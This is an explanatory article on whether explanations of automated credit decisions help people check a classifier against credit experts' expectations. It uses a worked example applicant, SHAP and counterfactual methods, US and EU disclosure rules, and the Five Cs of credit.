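# Do Explanations of Credit Decisions Help People Check a Classifier's Reasoning Against What Experts Expect?

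## How a credit classifier reaches a decision and how the decision is explained

A credit classifier is a model that estimates the risk that an applicant will default, or fail to repay as agreed, and uses the estimate to approve or refuse the application. Banks, card issuers and online lenders use such models for both consumers and small businesses. A model's inputs, such as income or missed payments, are called features. Models use anywhere from a few features to hundreds, and when a model combines them in complicated ways, nobody can tell why it made a decision just by inspecting it. Lenders therefore use additional software to explain each decision, often by listing the features that influenced it most.

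An explanation lets a person compare the stated grounds for a decision with the facts of the case and with what credit specialists think a sound decision should rest on. Specialists have settled views about this, many of them grouped under traditional headings such as the Five Cs of credit (character, capacity, capital, collateral and conditions). It is much less clear whether people who see an explanation notice more of the wrong decisions. An explanation may sound reasonable while misdescribing the model altogether, and even an accurate one may describe a bad model.

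### Learning from past loans

A classifier learns from loans whose outcome the lender already knows. *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring* (Wang, Lesner and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that the software company Intuit built for its small-business lending arm, QuickBooks Capital. Since 2017, the lender had issued tens of thousands of loans, which averaged $19,000 and ran for six to twelve months. Each applicant supplied about six months of bank transactions, from which the team computed features such as cash-flow trends and overdraft frequency.

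The team then labeled a loan as bad if payments were 60 or more days late or the lender had written it off, and as good if the borrower had repaid it or was within 30 days of finishing in good standing. It left out loans in good standing with more than 30 days left. This definition of default is a choice, and a lender that drew the line at 90 days would train a somewhat different model. Loan records also contain no outcomes for applicants the lender turned away.

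Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its estimates fit the labels as well as possible. The team trained its models on 75% of the data and tested them on the rest. One model was a scorecard, which lenders have long used. It sorts each feature into bins and gives every bin a weight, and the applicant's score is the sum of these weights. In the team's example, a credit history of less than a year gets −100 and one of more than eight years gets +100. Analysts judge how informative a bin is by its "weight of evidence", the natural logarithm of the share of good loans that fall in the bin divided by the share of bad loans that do. If 40% of good loans and 20% of bad ones went to people with long credit histories, that bin's weight of evidence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

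The main alternative was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues compared the models by the K-S statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of good and bad loans (0 means no separation, 1 means perfect separation). XGBoost reached 0.437, the scorecard 0.410, a neural network 0.385 and plain logistic regression 0.335. XGBoost's result was about 7% higher than that of the scorecard, which a clerk could work out on paper. The comparison uses only one lender's data, but it is useful to remember when someone argues that a model must be opaque to be accurate.

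A classifier outputs a probability, and the lender must choose a threshold, the probability at which it starts refusing applications. In the Intuit data, refusing the riskiest 20% of applications would have cut the rate of bad loans from 8.5% to 4.9%. Of every 100 loans, 8.5 went bad, and about 3.9 of those would have remained among the 80 that the lender kept. The 20 refusals would therefore have stopped about 4.6 bad loans and about 15.4 good ones, so most of the people refused would have repaid. A refusal can follow from sound reasoning about risk and still fall on someone who would have repaid in full, so the later outcome of a single loan is a poor test of whether the decision was right.

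### One applicant, worked through

Ruth, an invented applicant, wants a loan for a used car, with the car as collateral. Her lender's model adds up the contributions of eight features, measured in log-odds. If *p* is the probability of default, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, and smaller probabilities have negative log-odds.

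The model starts from a base of −1.7, the average log-odds of default over all applicants. An applicant whose contributions were all zero would have a default probability of 0.15. Each contribution is the amount that one of Ruth's values raises (riskier) or lowers (safer) the log-odds.

| Feature | Ruth's application | Contribution | Odds of default multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | One, eight months ago | +1.1 | 3.00 |
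| Credit history | Long, 14 years | −0.3 | 0.74 |
| Card utilisation | High, 85% of her limits | +0.8 | 2.23 |
| Debt-to-income | Debt payments take 38% of income | +0.4 | 1.49 |
| Income | Above average | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| Savings | Above average | −0.3 | 0.74 |
| Loan-to-value | Low, 60% of the car's price | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| Postcode | Area with many past defaults | +0.9 | 2.46 |

The contributions sum to +1.9, which brings the log-odds to 0.2. Converting back gives

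p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.55

The lender's threshold is 0.5, so it refuses the loan. Setting the postcode contribution to zero lowers the log-odds to −0.7 and the probability to 0.33, so the lender approves the loan.

The postcode decided Ruth's case, but so did each of three other factors. Removing the missed payment would bring the probability down to 0.29, removing card utilisation would bring it to 0.35, and removing debt-to-income would bring it to 0.45. Ruth is close enough to the threshold that any one of the four tips her over it. The postcode stands out only to a reader who already thinks that where Ruth lives should count for little or nothing, and a reader can't get that opinion from calculations on the model.

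### Feature attributions

A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each feature a signed number for its contribution. Ruth's lender uses a model that adds up the features' contributions, so the contribution column is the attribution. An XGBoost model has no such column, because the effect of a missed payment may depend on how much the applicant owes on her cards.

The usual answer is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint gain fairly among the players of a cooperative game. Here the features are the players. Imagine revealing an applicant's features to the model one at a time and noting how far each one shifts the prediction when its turn comes. The shift can depend on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. For feature *i* out of *n* features:

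φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the model's average output when it has the applicant's values only for the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose that a missed payment alone would add 0.6 to the log-odds, high card utilisation alone would add 0.4, and the two together add 1.6. If the missed payment is added first, it contributes 0.6. If it is added after utilisation, it contributes 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.9. Utilisation's is likewise 0.7, and the two values add up to 1.6, as they should. In an additive model like Ruth's, the order makes no difference, so the Shapley values are the contributions in the table.

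Wang and colleagues computed Shapley values with the SHAP software package, took the feature with the largest value for each refused applicant, and translated it into one of about 100 standard reason codes. They then checked how often XGBoost and the scorecard would give the same code. The codes matched for about 52% of the riskiest tenth of loans and 42% of the least risky tenth. The team suspects that the codes differ where no single reason dominates, which seems right for applicants like Ruth. Both explanations may be correct, since the models differ and so do the ways of attributing their decisions to features. Still, a borrower's official reason for refusal would often have depended on which of two similarly accurate models the lender used.

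The team also reports that one important feature had no value for 84.7% of applications, and that the data recorded these missing values as zero. This coding can lead a model to learn a relationship backwards, and applicants then get a reason that is also backwards. To address this, the team recorded "missing" as a separate feature.

Even with the same model, an attribution depends on which group the applicant is compared with. *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons for a refusal. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Compared with all applicants, Ruth's missed payment ranks first, at +1.1. Suppose that people who only just pass average +0.7 for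 missed payments, +0.5 for card utilisation, +0.3 for debt-to-income and +0.1 for postcode. Compared with them, Ruth's missed payment is worse by 0.4 and her postcode by 0.8, so her postcode ranks first.

### Counterfactual explanations and decision rules

A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the application that would have reversed the decision. Software finds these changes by searching for the most similar application on the other side of the threshold. Ruth's card utilisation of 85% contributes +0.8 to her log-odds of default. Suppose 60% would contribute +0.5. Her log-odds would then be −0.1 and her probability of default 0.48, so the explanation could read: "Had you been using 60% of your card limits, we would have approved the loan."

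That is practical advice, and Ruth doesn't need to know any mathematics to follow it. But one decision has many counterfactuals, and the designer of the search determines which ones the applicant sees by defining what counts as "close" and which features may change. Designers often rule out changes that an applicant can't reasonably make. If the postcode is held fixed for this reason, it will never appear among the suggested changes, however much it affected the decision, and a reader couldn't tell from the explanation whether the lender's model relies on something it shouldn't.

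A decision rule gives conditions under which the model reaches a particular result. For Ruth, the rule might be that the model refuses applicants who have a recent missed payment, use more than 80% of their card limits and live in certain postcodes. Rules like this are easy to read, but it is also easy to trust them too much. An applicant who meets all three conditions but has an average debt-to-income ratio and otherwise shares Ruth's strengths scores −0.2, a probability of 0.45, and gets the loan. Adding a condition about debt would make the rule correct for her, but not for someone with a far higher income. It therefore helps to know a rule's precision, which is the share of matching applicants for whom the model gives the result stated in the rule, and its coverage, which is the share of all applicants who match. Some lenders also refuse automatically on certain grounds, and the CFPB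 gives bankruptcy as an example. In that case the rule is the decision procedure itself, so its precision is not in doubt.

### Who reads the explanations

Applicants know their own affairs, so they are best placed to catch false information. Ruth, for example, knows whether she missed that payment. Wang and colleagues cite a US Federal Trade Commission finding that a quarter of consumers spotted mistakes in their credit reports that could change their scores. But Ruth can't tell from one letter whether the model treats postcodes sensibly in general.

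A loan officer has Ruth's file and can telephone her, so the officer can catch a decision that is wrong for her particular case, for instance because the payment went astray while she was switching banks. A model validator, whose job is to test models before and during use, looks at thousands of explanations together and should catch faulty weighting, such as counting a postcode nearly as heavily as a missed payment. The regulator is concerned with unlawful grounds and untrue reasons. Postcodes matter here too, because in a segregated city they can stand in for ethnic origin. Experiments on explanations draw on this division of labour when they plant data errors and logic errors as test cases.

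Few researchers can get at a lender's own records, so most studies use public data:

- German Credit contains 1,000 loan applicants from a German bank in the 1970s, with 20 features each and a label of good or bad risk.
- HELOC, which the scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition on explainable models, covers about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 features drawn mostly from credit reports.
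- Freddie Mac, a US company that buys home loans from lenders, publishes origination details and monthly repayment records for tens of millions of mortgages.

### What the law requires lenders to explain

US Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB specifies that these must be factors the lender actually scored and must include every principal one, but lenders needn't say how or why a factor counted. Ruth's notice should therefore name her postcode. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a circular on refusals by complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the regulation remains in force.

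In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people may demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A formula alone does not meet this requirement, but a counterfactual explanation may.

The European Union's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, applies from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) entitles consumers to human intervention and a clear explanation when a creditworthiness assessment is automated. Article 2 excludes mortgages from the directive.

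The EU AI Act treats scoring individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main requirements for such systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. But it relies on classification rules that the amendment postponed, so it is unsettled whether applicants can invoke it yet.

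The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is due to apply from 1 January 2027. It requires lenders to describe an adverse decision and the technology's role in it, in plain language, within 30 days of the outcome. Applicants may ask the lender to correct false data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person review the decision. A federal notice is enough if it also meets Colorado's disclosure requirements.

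## What credit experts expect, and how their expectations are written down

A lender can disclose everything the law requires and still have refused Ruth for a bad reason. A reader can judge the reason by comparing it with an expert expectation, which is a recorded judgement by credit specialists about which features should matter, in which direction and how much, and which should not matter at all. A loan officer may suspect that something is wrong with Ruth's refusal, but nobody can compare that suspicion with thousands of explanations until someone writes it down as a statement that a model can violate.

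### Five forms of expectation

Suppose the specialists at Ruth's lender wrote down five expectations, each in a different form.

| Form | Expectation | Ruth's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | More missed payments never lower the estimated risk | Consistent: her missed payment adds 1.1 |
| Ranking | Debt-to-income outweighs anything about location | Violated: postcode adds 0.9, debt-to-income 0.4 |
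| Size | Card utilisation above 80% roughly doubles the odds of default | Consistent: it multiplies them by 2.23 |
| Combination | High card utilisation counts for more if the applicant has also missed a payment | Violated: the model adds 0.8 either way |
| Exclusion | Postcode has no effect | Violated: without it, she gets the loan |

Direction is among the most widely used forms, according to *Why Groups Matter* (2024), and its technical name is individual monotonicity. Let *f* be the estimated probability of default, *xᵢ* the number of missed payments and *x*ᵣ all the other features. The model is monotonic in missed payments if, for every applicant and every *c* > 0,

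f(xᵢ, xᵣ) ≤ f(xᵢ + c, xᵣ)

Under this condition, adding missed payments while holding everything else fixed never lowers the estimate. The inequality is reversed for income, because higher income should mean lower risk. A model that ignores missed payments also meets the condition, because the two sides can be equal.

This condition covers every possible applicant, but a feature attribution covers only one. Suppose the model adds −0.2 for no missed payments, +1.1 for one and +0.9 for two. Ruth's explanation would look sensible, even though a second missed payment would lower her estimated risk. To find the fault, a validator would have to vary the number of missed payments and watch the output, or compare the explanations of many applicants.

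Rankings have a formal version too. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) puts it in plain words: with the same number of late payments, the later the customer pays, the worse the effect on the score must be. If *xᵢ* counts payments more than three months late and *xⱼ* counts payments less than three months late, the condition is

f(xᵢ, xⱼ + c, xᵣ) ≤ f(xᵢ + c, xⱼ, xᵣ)

A model can get every direction right and still rank categories of lateness in the wrong order. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) describes a model that met the direction condition for each category of lateness but, for an applicant with three late payments, treated 60–89 days late as less risky than 30–59 days late. Under such a model, a borrower who is a month behind could improve their score by waiting another month to pay.

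The expected size of a feature's contribution is harder to specify. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) gives the weights that FICO publishes for the five categories in its scores: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and credit mix. The first three categories have 44%, 38% and 19% of their combined weight. Without their signs, Ruth's contributions for the matching features are 1.1, 0.8 and 0.3, or 50%, 36% and 14% of their total. The two sets of percentages are similar, but FICO's describe its scores in general, and the same model could produce a quite different split for an applicant who had never missed a payment. Anyone who writes down an expected size has to say whether it applies to the model as a whole or to single decisions.

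Exclusion means that *f* stays the same whatever value the feature takes. A lender can guarantee this for the postcode by removing it from the model's inputs. But if the car dealer's address is still an input, it may provide much of the same information.

### Where expectations come from

Researchers can ask credit experts to list and rank features in a questionnaire, or to talk through real applications in an interview. Experts may not weigh features the way they say they do, so some researchers observe their decisions instead. *Expertise in Credit Granting* (Andersson, 2001) reviews several ways to do this, including having lenders think aloud and recording which information they look up.

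Published studies are another source of expectations, and one project described later collected the features that appear in 33 papers. Lending policies and scorecards are more specific. A policy may set a maximum debt-to-income ratio, and a scorecard gives a direction and a size in points for every bin. But a scorecard usually reflects more than expert judgement, because its points come partly from fitting the card to past loans.

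Some public datasets come with expectations about their features. According to *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), FICO supplied directions for many of the HELOC features and asked entrants in its competition to respect them. Elsewhere the modeller often sets the directions. In the experiments of *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), the modeller does so using domain knowledge and also groups the features in advance. The "expert" who chose a published set of directions may therefore be a data scientist with no experience of approving loans.

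Work domain analysis is more systematic. It comes from the engineering of control rooms and similar workplaces, and it maps a field from its purposes down to the quantities that people can measure. For Ruth's loan, a map might look like this:

| Level | Car lending |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Lend profitably to people who can repay |
| Priorities | Balance expected losses against interest; treat applicants equally |
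| Functions | Judge willingness to repay, ability to repay and the value of the security |
| Processes | Track past repayments; compare income with debts; value the car |
| Measurable quantities | Missed payments, debt-to-income, loan-to-value |

Moving down a level shows how something is achieved, and moving up shows why it matters. Debt-to-income leads up to ability to repay, but it is hard to find a similar link for the postcode. An analyst moving down from ability to repay would soon reach job security, for which Ruth's lender has no feature. A questionnaire about the model's existing features would probably miss that gap. Dikmen used this method in *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence* to find domain knowledge that explanations lacked, then tested additions to those explanations on users.

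### What legal experts found missing

Specialists also have expectations about the explanation itself. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) contacted about thirty experts on European data protection law and obtained nine valid questionnaires and six interviews of about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, participants took the role of a bank's internal legal consultant. The bank's model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the team had trained it on a corrected version of the German Credit data.

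Every participant saw a chart of the features that mattered most across all applicants. Each also saw two of three explanations of individual decisions: SHAP values, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of decision rules. They reviewed these for one applicant the model had correctly classified as high-risk and one it had incorrectly classified as high-risk.

The general chart did worst, because it contained nothing about the customer. One participant wrote that "it does not seem possible to build up a coherent argument" from it. Participants found the SHAP plots confusing, though some thought that a customer would at least know where to inquire further. The counterfactuals let customers check that the bank had entered their data correctly, but participants mostly thought them inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. Participants asked for text in plain language, the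 weight of each factor in the customer's own case, and information about the training data. Two interviewees argued strongly for a justification of why the decision respects the law, in addition to an explanation of how the model reached it. Participants' answers differed little between correct and incorrect refusals.

One of the counterfactuals would probably have surprised a loan officer. The applicant had no checking account and at most two dependants. According to the table, the model would have approved the same person with an overdrawn account and three or more dependants. More dependants normally leave less money for repayments, so this looks like a violation of the expected direction. The comments that State and colleagues report are about clarity, completeness and legal rights, as one would expect from lawyers. The study is therefore good evidence of what these lawyers want from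 an explanation, but contains little about what a sound credit decision should rest on. The team also recruited mostly academics through its own network and concedes asking some leading questions.

### Learned rules in place of a loan officer

Few datasets record the reasons loan officers gave for their decisions. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (Hind, Wei and Zhang, 2020) tests a method developed at IBM that needs such reasons in its training data. The method merges each decision and its reason into one label, such as "refuse: high debt", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict that label.

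As a substitute for a loan officer, the team ran a rule-learning algorithm on the HELOC data and rounded the thresholds to make them look more human (63% became 60%, for example). The resulting rules approve an applicant who meets either of these descriptions:

- Revolving debt, such as card balances, is at most 60% of the limits, more than 85% of credit agreements have never been delinquent, accounts are over four years old on average, and there was no delinquency in the last 12 months.
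- Revolving debt is at most 40% of the limits, and there were no credit inquiries in the last two years.

Ruth uses 85% of her card limits, so she fails both, and her label would be "high debt". Her missed payment eight months ago probably breaks a condition too, but in the basic version of the data, high debt is enough by itself and the label leaves out the rest.

The team then replaced the real outcomes with decisions and reasons generated by the rules. A random forest reproduced both almost perfectly, even with more than 30 possible reasons. Accuracy fell only slightly when 10% of the training examples had reasons attached. This shows that a classifier can learn to give reasons in a specialist's vocabulary if the reasons follow consistent rules, and that it may not need many examples with reasons attached.

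The rules can't show what loan officers think, because no loan officer took part. An algorithm found them by fitting repayment records, and they match the actual outcome for 71% of applicants. They roughly summarize what went with repayment in one dataset. If someone used them as "expert expectations" to judge a second model trained on the same data, agreement would mostly show that two algorithms had found similar patterns. Hind and colleagues acknowledge this and name using reasons produced by people as a next step.

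### Belief, prediction and permission

The IBM rules are used to represent beliefs but come from data about outcomes, and it is easy to substitute one for the other without noticing. "Postcode should not count" could mean that specialists believe postcodes don't predict default, that postcodes in fact don't predict it, or that a lender has no right to use them even if they do. Interviews can establish what specialists believe, and loan records can establish what predicts default, but what a lender may use is a question of law and fairness that can't be settled by making a model more accurate.

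Experts' beliefs about direction do fairly well when researchers test them against outcomes. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained models on five public datasets with and without requiring the expected directions. Koklev compared the models' AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Requiring the expected directions reduced AUC by between 0.1% and 2.4%, depending on the dataset. When Koklev reversed the directions, the average AUC loss with XGBoost rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on one dataset of 150,000 borrowers it rose from 0.2% to 21.2%.

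This result supports the specialists, but the test somewhat favored them, because Koklev checked the directions against the training data before fixing them and left doubtful features unconstrained. Age was one such feature, since its relation to risk is often U-shaped. The results were also much less clear-cut for Polish companies, where 41 of 64 financial ratios had a required direction. In that data, imposing the wrong directions reduced performance only 1.6 times as much as imposing the right ones.

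Sometimes the data correctly contradict an expectation, and specialists change it once they find a reason for the surprising pattern. For example, an applicant with no loans is not necessarily the safest, even if risk is expected to rise with the number of loans. Such a person may have no repayment history, so the lender knows less about them. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) notes that credit scorers commonly exempt the value zero from the direction rule for features such as the number of open credit lines.

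A surprising pattern can also be noise. In a widely used dataset of credit card clients, the default rate doesn't rise steadily with lateness once bills are three or more months overdue. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) points out that only 122 training examples are that late. If half of 122 people default, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so a dip could easily be due to chance. The paper imposes the expected direction mainly on the ground that penalising people for paying sooner would feel unfair, an argument that would still hold if the dip were real.

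Old prejudices are the hardest case because an expectation can be sincere, widely shared and even predictive, yet lenders still shouldn't act on it. The German Credit data come from 1973–75 and include a feature that combines sex with marital status and another that marks foreigners. Someone reconstructing expectations from lending practice at the time might well record that both should count. European data protection law now bars fully automated decisions based on special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, unless the person explicitly consents or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it. Sex isn't one of those categories, but equal-treatment law covers it separately. A list of expectations is much more useful if each entry is labelled as resting on belief, evidence or permission, because readers otherwise can't distinguish a prejudice from the 1970s from a well-tested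 finding about missed payments.

### When experts disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that credit experts agree with one another, but real loan officers may not. A noise audit, in which many people judge identical cases independently, would show whether they do. Olivier Sibony described one at an investment firm to McKinsey Quarterly. Analysts valued the same company from the same accounts, and any two of them differed by 44% on average. Senior leaders had not known that the gap was so large.

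Those analysts weren't lenders, and comparable figures for loan officers are hard to find. Andersson gave two realistic small-business applications to 23 senior loan officers, 19 junior ones and 19 business students. The senior officers looked up more information and leaned towards refusal. Across Andersson's studies, experienced lenders seemed capable and careful, but they tended to disagree and to make contradictory judgements. Two applications are too few for a good estimate of how often that happens. In a related profession, *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) found that the ratings US bank examiners give to banks depend partly on who the examiner is.

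The same officer may also judge differently from one day to the next. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) studied a large US credit union whose officers could use "soft" information, such as personal impressions of a borrower. Decisions that used it led to worse loans when officers were busy, before weekends, around national holidays, and when the officer and borrower were both men. The last result suggests that some favourable impressions reflected familiarity more than risk.

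An audit of loan officers should correct for agreement by chance. Suppose that two officers each approve 70% of applications and agree on 80% of them. Deciding at random, they would still agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieve:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The effect of disagreement among officers depends on where they disagree. Hind and colleagues simulated officers who use slightly different thresholds for "high debt". The chance that an officer puts an applicant with debt *x* at or below a threshold *t* is 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − x)/s)), where *s* sets how much officers vary. With *t* at 60% and *s* at 5 points, an applicant at 57% gets the label "high debt" about 35% of the time, while Ruth, at 85%, gets it over 99% of the time. In the simulation, accuracy declined only gradually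 as this variation grew. Real officers may also disagree about which features count at all, and that could affect Ruth as much as any other applicant.

Disagreement also limits how well any model can match the experts. When the two officers disagree on an application, a model can match only one of them. If they disagree on 20% of applications, its average agreement with the pair can't exceed 90%, however good its reasoning. Averaging the officers' views into a single expectation would hide this limit, so it is better to record both views and note where they differ.

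## Features grouped by the concepts lenders use

Two loan officers who disagree about Ruth may still be asking the same questions, such as whether she can afford the payments and what the lender could recover if she stopped making them. The Five Cs group such questions under headings. Some researchers use these headings to choose a model's features or arrange its explanations, hoping to make the model's reasons easier for people to judge.

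### The Five Cs of credit

The table below sorts Ruth's features under the Five Cs and adds up each group's contributions to her log-odds of default.

| Heading | What lenders look at | Ruth's features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Record of handling debt | Missed payment +1.1, credit history −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Capacity | Ability to pay out of income | Card utilisation +0.8, debt-to-income +0.4, income −0.5 | +0.7 |
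| Capital | The borrower's own savings and assets | Savings −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Collateral | Property the lender can take after a default | Loan-to-value −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Conditions | Purpose and terms of the loan, state of the economy | Postcode +0.9 | +0.9 |

These short definitions follow Capital One's *What are the 5 C's of credit?*, a US lender's guide for consumers. The guide is most specific about capacity, citing a CFPB recommendation that homeowners keep debt payments to 36% of income or less and that renters keep theirs lower. Ruth's 38% is above the recommended level whether she owns or rents.

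The headings are older than credit scores, and lenders have changed them over time. Barry Popik's *Three C's of Credit (Credit reputation, capacity and collateral)* collects dated quotations, including "character, capacity and capital" from an 1871 yearbook and "character, capacity and collateral" from a 1923 newspaper. It also quotes a 1993 article in the magazine *Black Enterprise* that said lenders often judged African Americans by a fourth C, "the color of their skin". The meanings of the headings have changed too. According to *Mindsets and Management* (2025), character once included a borrower's work habits, local reputation and personal life, and lenders accepted that personal opinion played a part in judging it. Capital One now uses the word as another name for credit history. A loan officer's assessment of "character" and a model's can therefore be based on quite different information.

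According to Open Risk Manual's *Five Cs Of Credit Analysis*, nobody has published the Five Cs as a formal framework, and definitions vary widely. "Conditions" is perhaps the vaguest heading, because it covers the loan's purpose, its size and interest rate, and the wider economy, which have little to do with one another. The headings also overlap, since people with steady incomes find it easier to build good payment records. Collateral mainly reduces what the lender loses after a default, so an expert could, without contradiction, expect it to matter a lot to the lending decision and only a little to the estimated probability of default, which is all that Ruth's model calculates.

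A modeller can use the five Cs in three ways: keep only features that together cover all of them, combine the features under each C into one new feature, or leave the model unchanged and add up its feature attributions under each C. The first two methods produce domain-structured features, meaning features that match the concepts specialists use. They also change what the model computes, while adding up attributions changes only the explanation the reader sees.

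### Selecting features that cover all five

In *Infusing domain knowledge in AI-based "black box" models for better explainability*, Islam, Bundy and colleagues (2019) tried the selection method on mortgages. They began by listing the features in 33 research papers on mortgage default. Credit scores appeared in 26 of the papers, loan-to-value in 20, postcodes in seven, and whether the borrower was currently behind on payments in four.

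They then used Apriori, an algorithm that finds items which often occur together, to look for sets of up to eight features that papers used together. A set counted as "frequent" if it appeared in at least 5% of the 33 papers, so two papers were enough. The algorithm found 4,691 such sets. This count overstates how much researchers agree, because every subset of a frequent set is also frequent, and one set of eight features therefore accounts for 255 entries.

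Next, the team kept only the sets with exactly eight features, which left 231. They assigned features to the Five Cs and discarded every set that missed one of the Cs, which left 25. The assignment was as follows:

- Character: credit scores
- Capacity: debt-to-income and current lateness
- Capital: the unpaid balance of the loan
- Collateral: loan-to-value, in several versions
- Conditions: interest rates, state and postcode

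Some of these choices are debatable. Lenders normally use "capital" to mean money the borrower has, but an unpaid balance is money the borrower owes. Capital One puts late payments under character. The interest rate partly reflects the lender's earlier judgement of the borrower's risk, so a model that uses it is relying in part on that judgement.

The team took 113,130 mortgages from the Freddie Mac data, of which 198 had defaulted. They trained five algorithms on 70% of the loans and tested them on the other 30%. They ran each algorithm once with 30 features from the original data and once with each of the 25 sets, and reported the best of the 25 results. One of the algorithms, a support vector machine, separates defaults from other loans with a boundary. Another, extra trees, is a variant of the random forest that chooses its cut-off points at random.

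The main results are for recall, the share of actual defaults that a model catches. The test set held about 59 defaults. Together with the precision figures (the share of flagged loans that really default), this makes it possible to convert the team's results into numbers of loans:

| Algorithm | Recall, 30 features | Recall, best set of eight | Defaults caught, of 59 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
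| Neural network | 0.831 | 0.847 | 49 → 50 | 9 → 13 |
| Support vector machine | 0.881 | 0.763 | 52 → 45 | 94 → 100 |
| Random forest | 0.831 | 0.932 | 49 → 55 | 0 → 1 |
| Extra trees | 0.831 | 0.797 | 49 → 47 | 0 → 1 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.932 | 0.949 | 55 → 56 | 4 → 2 |

Islam, Bundy and colleagues conclude that domain knowledge can make opaque models more explainable with little or no loss of performance.

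### How much the 2019 result shows

The random forest's rise in recall amounts to six loans, though it looks large as a percentage. Together, the five algorithms caught 254 defaults with the original features and 253 with the selected ones.

Picking the best of 25 sets also inflates the result. Suppose all 25 were as good as the original features, and the team had tested each on its own fresh sample of 59 defaults. Each set would catch 49 on average, but the best of the 25 would typically catch about 54 by luck. The real sets share many features and the same test loans, so luck would have raised the best score by less than that. Still, the team chose the best set on the same loans it used to report the score, and a third batch of loans would have avoided the problem. For extra trees, even the best of the 25 sets caught fewer defaults than the original features did.

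The experiment also doesn't compare these results with those from the team's 206 other frequent sets of eight features, which did not cover all five Cs. If those sets had done equally well, the results would be due to using fewer features, not to covering the five Cs. Using fewer features did cut the neural network's running time from 459 seconds to 23.

The task also differs from Ruth's. All six example sets in the paper include the number of days the borrower is currently behind on the mortgage. That number is very informative about default, but a lender deciding on a new application can't know it. The models were used to monitor existing loans, and eight features may be enough for that when one of them is current lateness.

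None of this is evidence against the Five Cs. Eight familiar features do seem to perform about as well as thirty in some cases. The claim about explainability has much less support, because the team inferred it from the features being few and familiar, without asking anyone to use an explanation. The team also left for later the question of how much each feature contributes to a single prediction.

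### One constructed feature per concept

Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, took up that problem with five constructed features, one for each C. To build each one, they multiplied the value of every feature under that C by a correlation coefficient, presumably its correlation with default, and added up the results:

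C = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ

Suppose Ruth's lender did this for capacity, measuring each feature in standard deviations from the average. Ruth is at +1.5 for card utilisation, +0.5 for debt-to-income and +0.8 for income, and the correlations with default are 0.20, 0.10 and −0.15. Her capacity feature is

0.20 × 1.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.23

Another applicant has average income and average card use, but a debt-to-income ratio 2.3 standard deviations above the average. This applicant's capacity score is also 0.23. The model receives only this score, so it must treat the two applicants' capacity as identical even if one of them is a much worse risk. No later explanation can recover the difference, because the model never received it. The formula can also count the same problem twice, since large card balances also raise debt payments.

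The team published a chart that divides one borrower's prediction among the five Cs, and reported a negligible loss of performance. They also proposed a score for explainability that favours explanations with fewer parts, and left studies with people for future work. Two years later, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021), a survey that uses the same mortgage data, still described evaluation with people as neglected.

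### Adding up attributions afterwards

Adding up the features' attributions within each group doesn't change the model, so it can't make the predictions worse. *Credit Scores* (2024) did this for a model that predicts default, using FICO's five categories. Amounts owed accounted for 50% of the variation in how the model ranked borrowers by risk, compared with 30% for the credit score. Length of credit history accounted for 9%, compared with 15% for the credit score, and new credit for 3%, compared with 10%.

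Grouping features by category is a practical way to compare a model with a published expectation about how much each category should matter. But the scoring companies don't disclose which features they count in which category, so the researchers had to assign the features themselves. Some of the gap between the model and the published expectation may come from those assignments.

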